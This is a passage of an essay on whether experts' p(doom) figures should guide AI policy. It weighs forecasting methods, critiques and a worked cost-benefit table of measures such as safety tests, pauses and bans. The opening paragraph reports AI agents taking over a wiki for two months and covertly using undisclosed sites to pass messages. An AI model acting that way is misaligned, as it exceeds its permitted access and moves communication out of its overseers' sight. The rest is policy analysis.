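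Officials who leave out the number may still take the danger seriously, because they often act on incidents. Sanders arranged his Senate briefing of 16 September 2026 to discuss the break-in at Hugging Face and what he called the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. Stan reports that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki for two months, and that six research groups had just found them using at least ten other undisclosed sites to pass messages. Senators could ask Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the break-in, which controls had failed and who had known about it. They could also ask Hinton about the basis for his 10–20% estimate, which he had already called a gut feeling.

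## Whether the numbers should guide policy

Officials who leave experts' odds out of laws and reports are doing roughly what some critics recommend. Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists whom Shendruk cited against Hubinger's figure, make the fullest case for this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to governments acting on forecasts of AI catastrophe, because a government that limits people's freedom should give them reasons they can examine. They don't mind researchers making such forecasts or companies using them privately. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, they write, anyone would ask for the evidence, and they want policymakers to ask for the evidence behind a p(doom) too.

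They think a forecaster can justify a probability only by counting similar past events, by calculating it from a reliable theory, or by judgement. They argue that none of these works for AI catastrophe.

### Counting and calculating

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from a reference class, a set of similar past cases such as other drivers in the same city. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by only 20%. Political events are harder to classify. Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters, noted that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows whether anyone will build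 a superintelligence or lose control of it.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that many of the gravest risks have no clear reference class. Hickman works for Metaculus and used to work for the Forecasting Research Institute, so she has a professional interest in forecasting. She cites James Acton, who compared forecasting nuclear war from one wartime use and several close calls to forecasting an American election using only results from before 1804. Acton still thinks people should try, because trying makes them ask what would raise the odds. This is a good answer to the claim that unprecedented events can't have probabilities, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead that the estimates for AI are bad. Acton's comparison suggests that the estimates for nuclear war are bad too.

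A reliable theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have never watched a giant asteroid hit the Earth, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones should happen. There is no accepted model of how AI will develop or how people will govern it.

Even plentiful data might not be enough for a reliable estimate of extinction risk. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal uses a published list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The death tolls follow a regular curve, and extending it to the whole of humanity gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But titotal advises against taking this figure seriously, because the curve fits data covering three orders of magnitude and the extension adds seven more. If the curve bent down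 very slightly, the answer could be a thousand times lower. AI has caused too few deaths for anyone to fit a curve, and those deaths involved today's systems, not the future ones people fear.

One new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, is trying to start a record. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes how its AI forecasters estimate the chances of AI-caused disasters ranging from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses to the death of a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. People will be able to check the forecasts of smaller disasters, and Harford thinks those might reveal something about the larger ones. titotal's example is a reason not to expect much from this kind of extrapolation, but a record of accidents could at least show whether the harm is growing.

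### Judgement and its errors

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have only their judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons participants gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament and found mostly the kind of speculation anybody might offer about superintelligent machines. The AI experts also disagreed widely. A quarter put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

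titotal describes several ways for such judgements to go wrong, and they don't all push estimates in the same direction. Modesty can make an estimate too high. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that nothing will happen, and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, or 700 times lower.

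Splitting a forecast into steps can make it too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, partly by assuming that he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. A candidate who survives one stage is probably more likely to survive the next, so multiplying the chances as if the stages were independent made the estimate too low. Anyone who fills in Growiec and Prettner's formula for p(doom) without considering how each step affects the next could make the same mistake.

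Forecasters also copy one another. If a prominent researcher says 5%, less confident colleagues may settle near 5%, and their agreement then looks like independent confirmation.

Hickman's best argument is that other people can find errors in a number more easily than in a phrase. She imagines one person who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, moves only to 10.2%. Readers can see from these numbers why the attack matters more to the first person, who had thought it unlikely.

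Hickman's example also contains a mistake. If the chance of the attack was 1%, and the chance of catastrophe after it would be one in a thousand, the overall risk was at least one in 100,000 from the start, ten times the first person's estimate. Hickman apparently missed this, but the mistake supports her argument, since nobody could have found it if the first person had only said "very unlikely".

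Narayanan and Kapoor think numbers mostly add false precision. They argue that experts turn vague fears into exact-looking figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They prefer plain words, and they praise the bluntness of the one-sentence statement on extinction that Rishi Sunak quoted, although they strongly disagree with it. But plain words can be misunderstood too, as they were when the Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that the Cuban invasion had "a fair chance".

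### What a track record can show

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, to argue that even a superforecaster's record is no guide to how well they forecast rare disasters. F and G both know the true probability of every event. F reports it, but G never gives less than 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F is the better forecaster, but their answers differ only when the true chance is below 1%, and those answers barely affect their average scores. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F and G would each need to make about a hundred million forecasts before F was 95% likely to be ahead on the logarithmic score, a standard way to grade forecasts. On the Brier score, another standard measure, they would need about a trillion.

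Those totals are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, which lets luck hide the difference between them. If they forecast the same events, as in a tournament, the first total falls to roughly a hundred thousand. That is still far more than a normal forecasting record contains, so a good record on ordinary questions can't show whether someone who says 1% for a rare disaster should have said one in a million.

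Narayanan and Kapoor add that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens. Unsure forecasters therefore have a reason to choose the high end of their range. But the penalty, like Metaculus points, is meaningless for forecasts of extinction itself, because no one would be left to receive it.

Hickman points to a case where regular updates were useful. In December 2021, Metaculus opened a question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% within days, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera ran an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. However, those forecasters had fresh news about the troops, and nothing comparable would help them update an estimate of AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works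 in geopolitics, and they support forecasting AI's abilities and economic effects. The two sides disagree about whether someone who forecasts AI's progress well deserves more trust on extinction. Such a record probably deserves a little more trust, since people who are repeatedly surprised by how quickly AI improves must misunderstand something about it.

### Reasons that citizens can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor think that a state shouldn't limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They give the example of restricting open models, whose files anyone can download. Such a rule would burden many people and companies, and its supporters would have to explain why a speculative risk justifies the burden.

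Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, worries that numbers exclude the public, because once officials treat a question as technical, only people with approved expertise can take part in a decision that affects everybody. He draws on Sheila Jasanoff, who calls quantified risk assessments and forecasts "technologies of hubris". Recht also calls scenarios such as *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts", because they describe what the companies are already trying to build. The companies may be planning for those dates, but that would make the dates more credible, since the companies have huge sums to spend on meeting them. The argument is much less convincing about extinction, which Hubinger and his colleagues say they want to prevent.

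Narayanan and Kapoor's essay ends by claiming that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A reader who commented on the essay asked how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Hickman similarly asks by how much restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor list reasons why forecasters may overestimate the danger, for example that people who fear AI are more likely to take up the subject. They set aside the reasons why forecasters may underestimate it, arguing that people who want restrictions have to justify them. That is a reasonable rule for deciding who must make the case, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. People whom a company exposes to danger could also ask the company to justify itself.

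### A worked example

For some decisions it hardly matters who is right about the probability. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe if nobody takes the measure under discussion, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, r the fraction of the risk that the measure would remove, and C its cost. The measure is worthwhile if

p × r × L > C

or, rearranged, if p is greater than C / (r × L), which is the break-even probability.

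Suppose L is $100 trillion, which is roughly what the world produces in a year and a very low estimate of a catastrophe's cost. The three values of p are 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median; 5%, the median from the surveys of AI researchers; and 25%, the top of the 10% to 25% range that *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026) reports for Dario Amodei. The costs and effects of the four measures below are invented.

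| Measure | Cost | Risk removed | Benefit if p = 0.4% | If p = 5% | If p = 25% | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests and incident reports | $1 billion | 1% | $4 billion | $50 billion | $250 billion | 0.1% |
| Slower releases of the strongest models | $200 billion | 10% | $40 billion | $500 billion | $2.5 trillion | 2% |
| A pause of several years | $4 trillion | 50% | $200 billion | $2.5 trillion | $12.5 trillion | 8% |
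| A permanent ban | $40 trillion | 80% | $320 billion | $4 trillion | $20 trillion | 50% |

The tests are worth their cost at all three probabilities and the ban at none, so officials could decide on both without choosing between the superforecasters' estimate and Amodei's. The other two measures depend on the probability. Slower releases are worth their cost at 5% and 25% but not at 0.4%, and the pause only at 25%. To decide on these, officials only need to judge whether the probability is above 2% for slower releases and above 8% for the pause.

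Someone who put the risk at 0.01% would reject even the tests. The result depends just as much on r. If the tests removed 0.1% of the risk instead of 1%, their break-even probability would rise to 1%, and they would no longer be justified at 0.4%. Hardly anyone who publishes a p(doom) also publishes an estimate of how much a given policy would lower it. These three probabilities also cover different events and periods, so a real calculation would need a separate L for each.

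### When the loss is extinction

The formula becomes much less useful when L is human extinction. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, defines risk as a hazard multiplied by the value exposed to it and by how vulnerable that value is. For extinction, the value exposed could include every future human life until the sun burns out. If that makes L a million times larger than in the example, the break-even probability for the permanent ban drops from 50% to 0.00005%. The ban would then be worthwhile at a probability of 0.4%, or even one in a million.

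If the loss includes all the people who would never be born, it becomes so large that the probability hardly matters. Whether to count them is a moral question that no forecaster can answer. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. But they also acknowledge that a 1% chance of billions of deaths would justify drastic measures even without counting future generations, so they dispute the probability itself.

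Economists can get opposite advice from the same probability of catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner consider a planner who cares about everyone's welfare. If there is a limit to how much good extra wealth can do people, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might refuse to develop transformative AI if some risk remains. If welfare can keep growing without limit, the wealth from successful AI can outweigh the risk of extinction, though the planner would still pay a good deal for safety. Growiec and Prettner find the first assumption more realistic.

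### When a measure may raise the risk

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is uncertain whether AI policies will help or do harm, and by how much. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would leave everyone dependent on the same few models, so attackers could exploit one flaw everywhere. Spreading open models widely would have the opposite effects.

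In the example, suppose there is a 70% chance that the pause halves the risk, as planned, and a 30% chance that it doubles the risk, perhaps by handing the lead to a more reckless developer. On average the pause then removes only 5% of the risk (0.7 × 50% − 0.3 × 100%), and its break-even probability rises from 8% to 80%. For the values of p(doom) that most experts have published, the decision to pause would depend far more on what people think a pause does than on p(doom).

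Another reader of the 2024 essay pointed out that it is unclear what p should be when nobody takes the measure. For an asteroid, p is the chance of impact if people do nothing. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies already work on making it controllable because customers want that. An estimate that assumes this ordinary safety work could differ a lot from one that assumes none.

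### Ways to publish and use estimates

Some people give a range, as Amodei does. Giving a range is more honest than giving a single figure, and it can be enough for a decision. Both ends of Amodei's range, 10% and 25%, justify the first three measures in the table but not the ban. The middle half of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%, which settles the decision only for the tests and the ban. A range seems less conclusive than a single figure, and when it is wide, officials still have to choose.

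People can also state in advance what probability would make them act. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, argues that even a 1% chance that people will develop, within a decade, a technology they can't be confident of surviving calls for urgent research and precautions. This threshold avoids a lot of argument, because many people who disagree about p(doom) can agree that this chance is above 1%. But a 1% chance of building the technology is a lower bar than a 1% chance of catastrophe, and the essay leaves open which precautions should follow. A threshold also has to be justified, and the formula shows that it should be different for each measure.

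Governments could link their thresholds to events they can observe. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and collected 75 questions whose answers would change estimates of AI risk. A government could pick a few and announce what it would do if the answers pointed to higher risk. Everyone could see whether the event had happened, but the government would have to wait for it, and a sudden catastrophe might give no such warning.

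Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help whatever the risk is. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls several groups of measures "no regret" policies, including early warning systems, whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reports and more research on AI's risks. Their later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, accepts that AI could help attackers and recommends defences such as screening orders for synthetic biology and helping hospitals and power grids find their own software flaws. It sets a higher bar for measures that restrict people before any harm has occurred, burden people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. It recalls that the American government once tried to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking.

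The later essay is the better answer to their critics, because it compares policies and doesn't depend on the risk being small. But a government that adopted only no-regret policies would give up the two middle measures in the table, which are worthwhile only if the risk is fairly high. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways also asked why policies should have to work if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor don't strictly follow the rule themselves. They cautiously recommend promoting open models, which they admit might make a superintelligence harder to control. That makes sense only if they think a superintelligence is unlikely, so they are relying on an unstated probability. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens doubts that assumption. She thinks they may be nearly right about jobs in 2035, but that AI might change human life more than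 any earlier technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want anyone who publishes a forecast to explain how they made it and what evidence they used. They praise the report on the 2022 tournament for doing this, and say policymakers should ignore survey averages published without reasons. Most of the headlines about Hubinger dropped even the words "I personally think", so several pages of argument are unlikely to reach the public, though they could reach a minister's advisers.

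In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger suggests tracking estimates of existential risk over time, as economists have done with forecasts of growth and inflation since the 1960s. A rise from 2% to 6% in the same group's estimate would be informative even if both figures were badly wrong. For a fair comparison, the researchers would have to keep the wording of their questions the same for decades, including any mistakes.

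Even an accurate number can leave out what officials most need to know. A minister who knew that p(doom) was exactly 5% would still not know whether to guard the power grid, the gene-synthesis companies or the AI laboratories. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but they hadn't thought about whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. The story supports Hickman's view that numbers and scenarios work best together.
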